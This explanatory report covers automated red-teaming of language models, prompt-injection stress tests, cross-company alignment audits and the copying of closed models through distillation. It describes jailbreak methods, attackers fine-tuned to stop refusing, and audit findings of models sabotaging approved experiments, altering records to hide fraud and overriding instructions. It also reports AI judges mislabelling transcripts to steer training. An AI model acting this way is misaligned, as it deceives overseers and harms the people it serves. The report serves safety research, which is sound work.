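Whether a model is open still affects how well it resists manipulation. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested relied almost entirely on its outer filters for one task, and a downloaded model comes without such filters. Attackers who have the weights can also use methods other than prompting, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

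The two causes may also reinforce each other. Developers have less reason to spend months on refusals and filters if users can remove the refusals for a few thousand dollars and leave out the filters. The results for gpt-oss-20b and Inkling 2 Small suggest that some developers have made the effort anyway.

None of these studies can show how much of the gap is due to each cause. To find out, the same red team would need to attack one open-weight model twice using only prompts, first through a host with filters as strong as OpenAI's or Anthropic's and then on a private copy. The difference between the results would show how much the host's protections help. Repeating the test on a closed model of similar ability would show how much of the remaining gap comes from training.

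## Using one model to probe another

A language model can do much of a human red-teamer's work. It can question another model and choose each new question based on the previous answers, and its operator can run many copies at once. Developers use this automated red-teaming to find weaknesses before a release. Outsiders can also use it on a closed model, because it requires only the ability to send prompts.

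### Attacker, target and judge

Most systems divide the work into three roles:

- The attacker writes messages meant to bring out a particular kind of bad behaviour. In a safety audit, people usually call it the auditor.
- The target is the model under test. It receives the messages as if they came from a user or belonged to a simulated job.
- The judge reads the exchange and scores it, for example by how harmful the target's answer was.

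The attacker can use the target's answers and the judge's scores to choose its next message. One model can fill more than one role. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes audits in which GPT-5.5 was both auditor and judge. The targets were fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, so closed models filled all three roles. The audits used Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic.

For each version of GPT-4.1, the auditor held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns, 100 for each of 15 possible failures. A person spending ten minutes on each would need 250 hours per version. The versions averaged between 2.91 and 3.04 on a ten-point scale of concern, compared with 2.82 for the original model. Even 1,500 conversations leave some doubt about differences that small, because conversations about the same failure tended to get similar scores.

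Developers want this volume because they can fix only the weaknesses they know about. OpenAI gives this reason for training an attacker model to search for prompt injections, the hidden instructions used in agent hijacking. It used this model against its own browser agent.

### More than 600 pairs of models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how an attack's success depends on the abilities of the attacker and target models. They tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 attackers and 29 targets. All the attackers were open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna families. The targets included models from the same families and several closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

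Models with safety training often refuse to act as attackers. A strong model that refused would have looked like a weak attacker, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attacker models to stop refusing. The fine-tuning changed the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subject areas, by at most four percentage points.

The researchers tested each pair on up to 50 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with up to 25 attempts per request. They used four published attack methods, though not every method on every pair, and kept the best result. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked. The success rates are therefore close to a worst case and much higher than the chance that a single message succeeds.

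Attackers with higher exam scores did better, and the relationship was roughly linear, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Attack success fell as the target's score rose, slowly up to 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above it.

An attacking model's scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted its success better than its scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, although a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly. A better judge picked out the best attempt more reliably, but it hardly changed whether any of the 25 attempts succeeded.

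*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight attackers in a case study on faithfulness, which is roughly whether a model's answers stay true to the material it has. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini did best, succeeding 13.0% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded only 2.9% of the time against itself. General ability may therefore predict success at some kinds of attack much better than at others.

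### The capability gap as a formula

Panfilov and colleagues describe the relationship with log-odds, which turn a share p between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the attacker scores a on MMLU-Pro and the target scores t, the capability gap δ is:

δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

The log-odds of success are then a straight line in the gap:

logit(success rate) = kδ + b

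The slope k gives the effect of a larger gap, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The researchers fitted a line for each target, then used a median line with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79 for forecasts. For an attacker that scores 0.62 and a target that scores 0.80:

1. logit(0.62) = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49
2. logit(0.80) = ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39
3. δ ≈ 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90
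4. logit(success rate) ≈ 1.73 × (−0.90) − 0.79 ≈ −2.35
5. success rate ≈ 1 / (1 + e^2.35) ≈ 9%

The median line is hard to reconcile with the separate fits in the paper's appendix. The appendix lists 23 targets, excluding four outliers, and 22 of them have a b above −0.79. Their medians are k = 1.45 and b = 1.23. The table compares the predictions.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Success, median line | Success, middle values of separate fits |
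|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% | 48% |
| Same as target | Same as attacker | 0 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 68% | 93% |

In both versions, attacks succeed less often as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker, but the reported success rates differ widely. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than any particular percentage.

The evidence is also weaker for closed models. Every closed reasoning model in the study scored higher than every attacker, so none was tested against an attacker with an equal score. The separate lines also fit some of these targets poorly, explaining 29% of the variation in success rates for OpenAI's o3 and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 82% for the open-weight Qwen2.5 32B.

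Panfilov and colleagues used the median line to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. The forecast treats a person as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. This is a strong assumption, since people can apply what they learn on one task to the next and, as the researchers acknowledge, have found attacks that automated systems missed.

### The Llama models that did not fit

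The four outliers, the three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Based on the separate fit for Llama 2 13B, an equally capable attacker would succeed against it only about 2% of the time.

Vicuna 13B is a useful comparison because its developers built it from the Llama 2 base model. It scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, but its fit implies a success rate of 44% for an equally capable attacker. All the targets had the same safety instructions in their system prompts, so those instructions can't explain the difference. The lines fit the Llama 2 models badly, so the 2% estimate is rough, but a gap this large suggests that post-training can matter more than general ability.

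Meta's approach had the drawback that Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests as well. Panfilov and colleagues think Llama 3 8B may have resisted their attacks because Meta had trained it on similar ones. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so this resistance doesn't automatically carry over from one release to the next.

The researchers still removed the refusals of all four models to use them as attackers, so this resistance held only against prompts.

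### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can attack other models with very little preparation. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four reasoning models a single set of instructions and let them hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. The study used 70 harmful requests.

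The reported overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. With that many pairings, the overall rate is a poor guide to how often any one of them succeeded. If every pairing had an independent 10% chance of success on each request, about 98% of the requests would still succeed in at least one pairing.

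The results for each attacker are more informative. The table shows the number of requests for which each attacker got the highest harm score from at least one target.

| Attacker | Release | Requests, of 70 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 63 | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Closed | 61 | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 50 | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | Open-weight | 9 | 12.9% |

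Qwen3 often lost track of its role or gave away what it was doing, so general ability alone did not make it a good attacker.

The targets differed just as much. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximally harmful answer to only two of the 70 requests, whichever model was attacking. The count was 23 for the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, 24 for the closed o4-mini, 43 for GPT-4o and 63 for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.

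Hagendorff and colleagues also ran control tests. When they sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave the most harmful kind of answer only about 4% of the time. When they used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker on a smaller set, four of 900 answers reached the highest score. They conclude that reasoning ability is essential to the attacks, although results from one non-reasoning model are limited evidence for that.

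Adding a fixed safety instruction to every message the targets received worked well as a defence in a small test. With the instruction added, only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages led to a maximally harmful answer. The researchers did not measure whether it also made the targets less helpful. An operator could use this defence with either a closed or an open-weight model.

"Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents" warns of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of models weakens the safeguards of earlier ones. Panfilov and colleagues similarly advise providers to retest their existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

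### Whether an open or a closed model makes the better attacker

An outsider trying to break a proprietary model can usually rely more on an altered open-weight model than on a closed one to carry out the attack. The outsider can remove the open model's refusals, train it for the task and run it without anyone watching. A closed model may refuse to take part, and its provider can detect the activity and suspend the account. Some closed models do comply, however, as Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did when Hagendorff and colleagues used them to carry out attacks.

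Open-weight models usually trail closed ones in capability, but a lag of a few months may not lower an attacker's success rate much. If the attacker scores 0.86 on MMLU-Pro and the target 0.89, the median line predicts a success rate of about 22%, compared with 31% for an even match. The attacker could make up some of the difference with more attempts. Nobody has published a comparison of the best open-weight and closed attackers of late 2026, so this estimate is rough.

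Someone can run an open-weight attacker model privately, but its messages still go to the closed target, where the provider's filters and monitoring apply. The studies by Panfilov and Hagendorff measured whether attacks worked, but not how long a provider would have let them continue.

A developer that tests its own models has a better option than either, an internal model without the usual refusals. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI has used such a "helpful-only" model as an attacker. The strongest attackers may therefore be closed models that customers can't use. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* offers approved defenders a specialised model for security testing, which can give them some of the same advantage.

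### Weaknesses that carry over

Attacks that work on one model sometimes transfer to another, as they did in CAISI's hijacking contest. Open-weight models could therefore make closed models easier to attack, because an attacker could practise on a private copy of an open-weight model and send the closed model only the most promising attempts.

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks developed on one model work against another. Panfilov and colleagues report that some methods discovered by people transfer well, but that models trained to attack one target often do poorly against newer ones. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports tests of attacks on agents built with Qwen models and then with models from other families. Changing the family lowered the final success rate but did not eliminate the risk. Using an attacker from the target's own family was not the main reason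 attacks worked, so an outsider may not need a model from the same family to probe a closed model.

Old attacks seem to lose effectiveness quickly. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks from a public Gray Swan contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. It also cites evidence that attacks calculated from a model's weights work less well on larger, newer models. Stored attacks are therefore less of a threat, but a model that resists them isn't necessarily safe from an attacker that keeps adapting.

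### Stronger attackers, sturdier targets

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that second threat. They built 100 simulated tasks in which an agent reads a tool's output containing a hidden instruction. In one example, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the hidden instruction is to record health measurements. Several AI agents worked together to find a version of the instruction that the target agent would follow.

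The hidden goals were deliberately harmless because the test measured whether a model would follow any instruction from a source with no authority to give one. With a malicious instruction, a model might resist only because it recognises the harm. A model that fails the test might still refuse a dangerous instruction, but an attacker could combine several harmless steps to produce a harmful result.

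Every target, including models that had done well in public tests, became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. The open-weight Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash had particularly low resistance. The researchers had switched off Gemini's external protections, so Google's filters can't explain its better results. However, Google was testing its own models and may know more about how to defend them against this type of attack.

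OpenAI uses a strong attacker in training as well as testing. On 15 July 2026, it announced GPT-Red, an internal system that attacks the company's own models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). GPT-Red trains alongside a varied group of defending models, so each side faces opponents that keep improving.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's help, had one-sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol came out four months after GPT-5.5 and probably differed in other ways too, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement. Still, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with a real improvement in resistance.

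In *GPT-Red*, an attacker's success rate rose with the number of queries it made to the defender, so the rate means little without the query count.

Most researchers keep adaptive attackers for prompt injection private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one that others could download and rerun, and it had very little success even against older models. Outsiders who rely on public tools may therefore judge a new closed model safer than its developer's own tests would show.

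### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's closed models without needing the weights. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, and both companies relaxed some outer safeguards so filters would not interrupt the tests.

The Claude models kept to a system prompt very well when a user pushed against it, slightly better than OpenAI's o3. But OpenAI's test replayed unchanged conversations from human attacks on its own models. Claude's result shows that those weaknesses did not carry over well to Claude, but the test could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

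Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, though in one scenario it matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more errors. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

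Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulated scenarios. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and o3 behaved best. The other three cooperated more readily with misuse, including requests for detailed help making drugs. In VentureBeat's summary of both sets of results, reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

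In OpenAI's tests, o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better than Claude did, but in Anthropic's scenarios it was among the models that cooperated more readily with misuse. A company that tests only its own models with its own methods could miss a difference like this.

OpenAI warned against treating the exercise as an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models better and the scenarios were deliberately difficult. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, so they covered models it was already replacing.

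### Automated audits in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to audit models from six developers in simulated workplaces. In a research laboratory scenario, the model's team approved an experiment over its objection, and the audit measured whether the model secretly sabotaged the work. In a fraud scenario, the model worked for a founder who was hiding a payment from investors, and the audit measured whether the model altered company records to conceal evidence.

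Each model went through each scenario 20 times, and GPT-5.5 judged the runs. The table shows how many runs contained each behaviour for seven of the models.

| Model | Release | Secret sabotage | Altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 11 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 1 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open-weight | 0 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0 | 13 |
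| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 0 | 0 |

Closed models had both the highest and the lowest rates of sabotage, and Grok altered records almost as often as DeepSeek. Zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%, so small differences between models mean little. Gemini's 11 cases of secret sabotage are too many to dismiss as chance.

The researchers caution against using the results to rank models. They searched for scenarios that produced interesting failures and refined them on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 for the sabotage scenario. A different search might have exposed failures in other models. Gemini wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, so it may behave differently in a real laboratory.

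GPT-5.5 failed in two ways in the fraud scenario. In some runs, it helped the founder conceal the payment. In another, it sent private information from the founder's laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors, after the founder had told it to stop. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse to help in such a case but not act as enforcers. A test that checked only whether the model complied with the founder would have missed the second problem.

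The choice of auditor can greatly change the result. *ANCHOR* (2026) audited real coding and personal agents, including Claude Code and Gemini-CLI, with an auditor fine-tuned for the job. Its tests ran in a live environment, while Petri simulates the tools. On a scale of harm and risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 under Petri and 82.1 under ANCHOR. Giving Petri a stronger auditor model and ANCHOR's own tasks did not close the gap. A low score may therefore result from a weak audit rather than a safe model.

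### Errors by auditors and judges

Automated auditors seem to be much better at checking for a known problem than at finding an unknown one. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator had to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Under realistic conditions, a single investigator succeeded 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. A separate agent, which built tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, told altered models from unaltered ones in 88% of runs.

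Judges can introduce a different kind of error. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always "no". They were also told in the prompt that developers would use the "no" examples to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

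Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the prompt said that developers would discourage the behaviour in the "yes" examples, the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts had not changed, so the stated use of the labels must have influenced the judges. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged the refusal and then argued against a label that would discourage it in training.

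This kind of error can badly distort an audit. If a target disobeys in a share f of runs and the judge misses a share m of those cases, the measured rate is f × (1 − m), assuming no false alarms. With f at 50% and m at 74.4%, the measured rate would be only 13%.

Judges from other companies made fewer errors, with error rates from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. But the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend, so other judges might fail on other subjects. A stricter definition of disobedience cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model then gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls. Letting the judges formally decline also helped, although several Claude models still gave wrong labels in up to 26.7% of calls.

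Petri's auditor showed the same tendency when the researchers asked it to write a report and assign a label at the end of an audit. A developer that uses one of its models to audit another can reduce this risk by adding another company's model as a judge and having people read a sample of the transcripts.

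## Copying a closed model through its answers

Someone who can question a closed model can also save its answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. The student has its own weights and can differ from the teacher in size and design, but training makes it behave more like the teacher.

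### From questions to a trained student

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI companies, describes distillation as a cheap way to pass skills from a large model to a smaller one. With a closed teacher, a developer would:

1. Collect thousands or millions of tasks in areas where the student is weak, such as repairing software.
2. Send the tasks to the teacher through its API and save the answers.
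3. Discard refusals, repetitions and mistakes. For code and mathematics, a program can often check the answers.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining answers.
5. Test the student and collect more answers where it still fails.

The teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to score answers against written criteria, which gave DeepSeek a reward signal for reinforcement learning.

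The most valuable text is often the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A student model learns little from the answer "42" to a mathematics problem, but 2,000 tokens of working show it how to solve similar problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore usually show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of all of it.

### The training objective

When Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised distillation in 2015, they assumed that the student's developer could see the teacher's probabilities. For a language model, let cₜ be the question and the answer so far, and let p_T and p_S be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token v. Training then reduces:

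L_full = Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v | cₜ) × log [p_T(v | cₜ) / p_S(v | cₜ)]

This is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every position. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the token yₜ that the teacher's system picked, so the objective becomes:

L_text = −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | cₜ)

The second formula is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's answers in place of human ones.

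Suppose that after "The door was" the teacher gives "shut" a probability of 0.7, "closed" 0.2 and "locked" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the student's developer can see the teacher's probabilities, one example reveals all three errors, and L_full is 0.085. An example with only text contains one word, probably "shut", and none of the probabilities. Over many answers, L_text averages 0.887. Of this, 0.802 comes from the teacher's uncertainty, which the student can't reduce, and the remaining 0.085 is the same error that L_full measures.

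A copier therefore needs more examples when the probabilities are hidden, but can still copy the model. Text also has a practical advantage over probabilities, because the two models don't have to split it into the same tokens.

### Weights recovered through an interface

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used the probabilities returned by closed models to recover part of their weights. A model's last step multiplies a hidden state of d numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than d, but the scores can vary in only d independent ways because they are all computed from the same d numbers. With enough scores, Carlini and colleagues could work out d and then the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

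"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) recovered the final-layer matrix of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. This matrix converts a model's internal state into token scores. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the paper found the width of the internal state, d, and estimated that recovering the full matrix would cost under $2,000. The matrix is only one layer, so it isn't enough to run a model. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive, for example by restricting how customers could combine adjustments to token scores with reported probabilities.

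### Licensed and forbidden copying

Distillation is routine when the teacher's owner permits it. AI companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Google Cloud sells distillation as a service. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), Meta released its open-weight Muse Glimmer model in August and highlighted its use of distillation throughout training.

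The same training breaks a provider's terms if the provider has forbidden it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) treats unauthorized distillation of Gemini as intellectual property theft. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert, industrial-scale campaigns, which usually rely on fake accounts, stolen payment cards or stolen API keys. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies have to evade its geographic controls to query it.

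A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither US nor Chinese law has a workable definition of distillation, and that this is why American companies have lobbied instead of suing. A company that buys saved answers from a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms.

In a letter published in July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and co-signers Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorized data collection. They preferred targeted legal and commercial remedies to broad restrictions.

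### The disclosures of February 2026

On 12 February, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. The range of prompts suggested that someone wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not name a company, but attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world. It said its systems had recognised this campaign in real time.

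On the same day, OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI had detected new methods being used to hide the activity, according to Taipei Times (2026). Caixin reports that OpenAI traced most of the copying attempts it saw to China and a few to Russia.

Anthropic published the first detailed counts on 23 February. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, all made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It based these attributions on network addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within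 24 hours.

### Seven companies and a change of scale

The numbers were much larger by summer. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had carried out the largest known attack of this kind on the company. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) then described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table gives the report's counts for the five companies with published totals. Because the campaigns were counted over different periods, the table also gives daily averages, which are each total divided by the number of days.

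| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

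The other two companies were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which set up a reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax probably did so to collect its customers' exchanges.

Account numbers are harder to compare. Caixin reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in the June letter of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report gives nearly 5,000 accounts for the first of two pools, and more than 3,500 at the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. It also lists 5,380 accounts in a network used by Moonshot, over 1,500 used by Xiaomi and 273 used by Z.ai.

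Not every exchange became a training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already extracted. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, including one from an engineer whose code contained live passwords from several large Chinese companies. A benchmark run through either company's service at that time could have partly measured Claude instead of the company's own model.

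OpenAI disclosed a separate campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It began in the first week of July and targeted the models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated exchanges with the models until the reasoning reappeared in a form they could read. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or reach other users' conversations.

### The government's accusation and the replies

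Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say distillation is the core of how the companies develop models.

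Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. Later updates to V3 might explain why the two models are listed, but not why the advisory says they were distilled before their release. The list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose licence lets anyone use it freely, so it is a poor example of extracting a restricted model.

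China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to the Associated Press (2026). It had answered earlier claims about Kimi K3 in the same way. In its translation of that earlier statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, CSET notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is common in both countries. Both claims can be true if the Chinese companies distil only their own or open models, but the ministry's general defence of the technique doesn't answer the specific charge of fake accounts.

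Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* reports that none of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment on the advisory. In June, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told China's Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later.

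Outsiders can't check the American companies' logs, and those companies compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic also uses distillation as an argument for export controls it already supported. But some evidence comes from Chinese sources. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training domestic models on the output of American ones. Since several providers also report similar activity, large-scale copying very likely took place. There is less evidence in the documents of how much each company gained from it.

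### How much ability passes to the student

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which student models that learned from a teacher's exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than those that learned from summaries. Both groups learned from teacher material, so the test measured the extra value of the full reasoning, not the total value of distillation. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but the report doesn't give the size of the gains.

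Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai built hacking challenges and collected solutions to them from another American company's best model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. If so, some of the ability that later made GLM-5.3 a concern came from closed models.

Copied answers can't account for a whole model, however. Even if each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 151 billion tokens, or about 1% of a training run of 15 trillion. Alibaba had to get the rest elsewhere and pay for the computing to train on it. CNAS, a Washington think tank, regards such copying as a national security threat, but its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also credits China with the talent, energy and data to rival American developers.

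The 1% may still matter far more than its size suggests, because post-training uses much less text than the main training phase and strongly affects coding and agent work, the skills the campaigns targeted.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a model's performance. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that an earlier version, R1-Zero, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without worked examples from another model. But Mahmood points out in written testimony to a House committee that DeepSeek's paper also describes using external data to improve R1. The agencies add that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. This is a fair criticism if the figure is taken as the total cost, but it doesn't show how well R1 would have done without that data.

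The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it is only indirect evidence of the data's effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Measuring the data's effect directly would require training two copies of the same base model with equal computing power, one with the harvested answers and one without.

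In a White House memo from April, Michael Kratsios warned that distilled products could "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. His warning suggests that benchmarks may exaggerate what a student has learned. A student trained on answers to benchmark-like tasks may do well on those tasks and worse on unfamiliar ones.

In November, flagship Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 were running late after OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences against copying, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). New American rules restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres at about the same time, so the delays can't show which measure hurt more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*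 (2026) reports that Moonshot expected its usual six months between major releases to grow to a year or longer if it lost all overseas computing. This forecast suggests that copied answers are no substitute for chips.

Distillation probably explains a meaningful part of the recent progress of several Chinese open-weight models in reasoning, coding and agent work. The evidence isn't enough to estimate what percentage, and little of it applies to open-weight models from other developers.

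### Harmless answers and a model's refusals

A student model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards along with its skills. Someone collecting solutions to train the student has no use for refusals and discards them, and the provider's filters and account monitoring stay on the provider's machines. The student's developer has to add its own protections.

Individually harmless answers can also make a model without safeguards more capable in dangerous fields. A closed model's refusals apply to single requests, so they can't stop a student model from learning general reasoning skills from many permitted answers and later applying them to a forbidden subject.

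Refusals can still make a dangerous skill harder to copy directly. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to collect hacking solutions from Claude Fable 5, but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then chose Opus 4.6 and the other American company's model because their safeguards were weaker.

### Finding the copiers

Providers detect copying by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar requests about a narrow skill. A single request for help with data analysis looks the same whether it comes from a bank or from someone copying the model. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together. OpenAI now bans thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts in some weeks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

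Large networks can keep each account's traffic low. Moonshot's 300,000 relayed requests over ten days averaged fewer than six a day for each of the 5,380 accounts, well within what an ordinary customer might send. Some networks also mix copying requests with those from unrelated customers.

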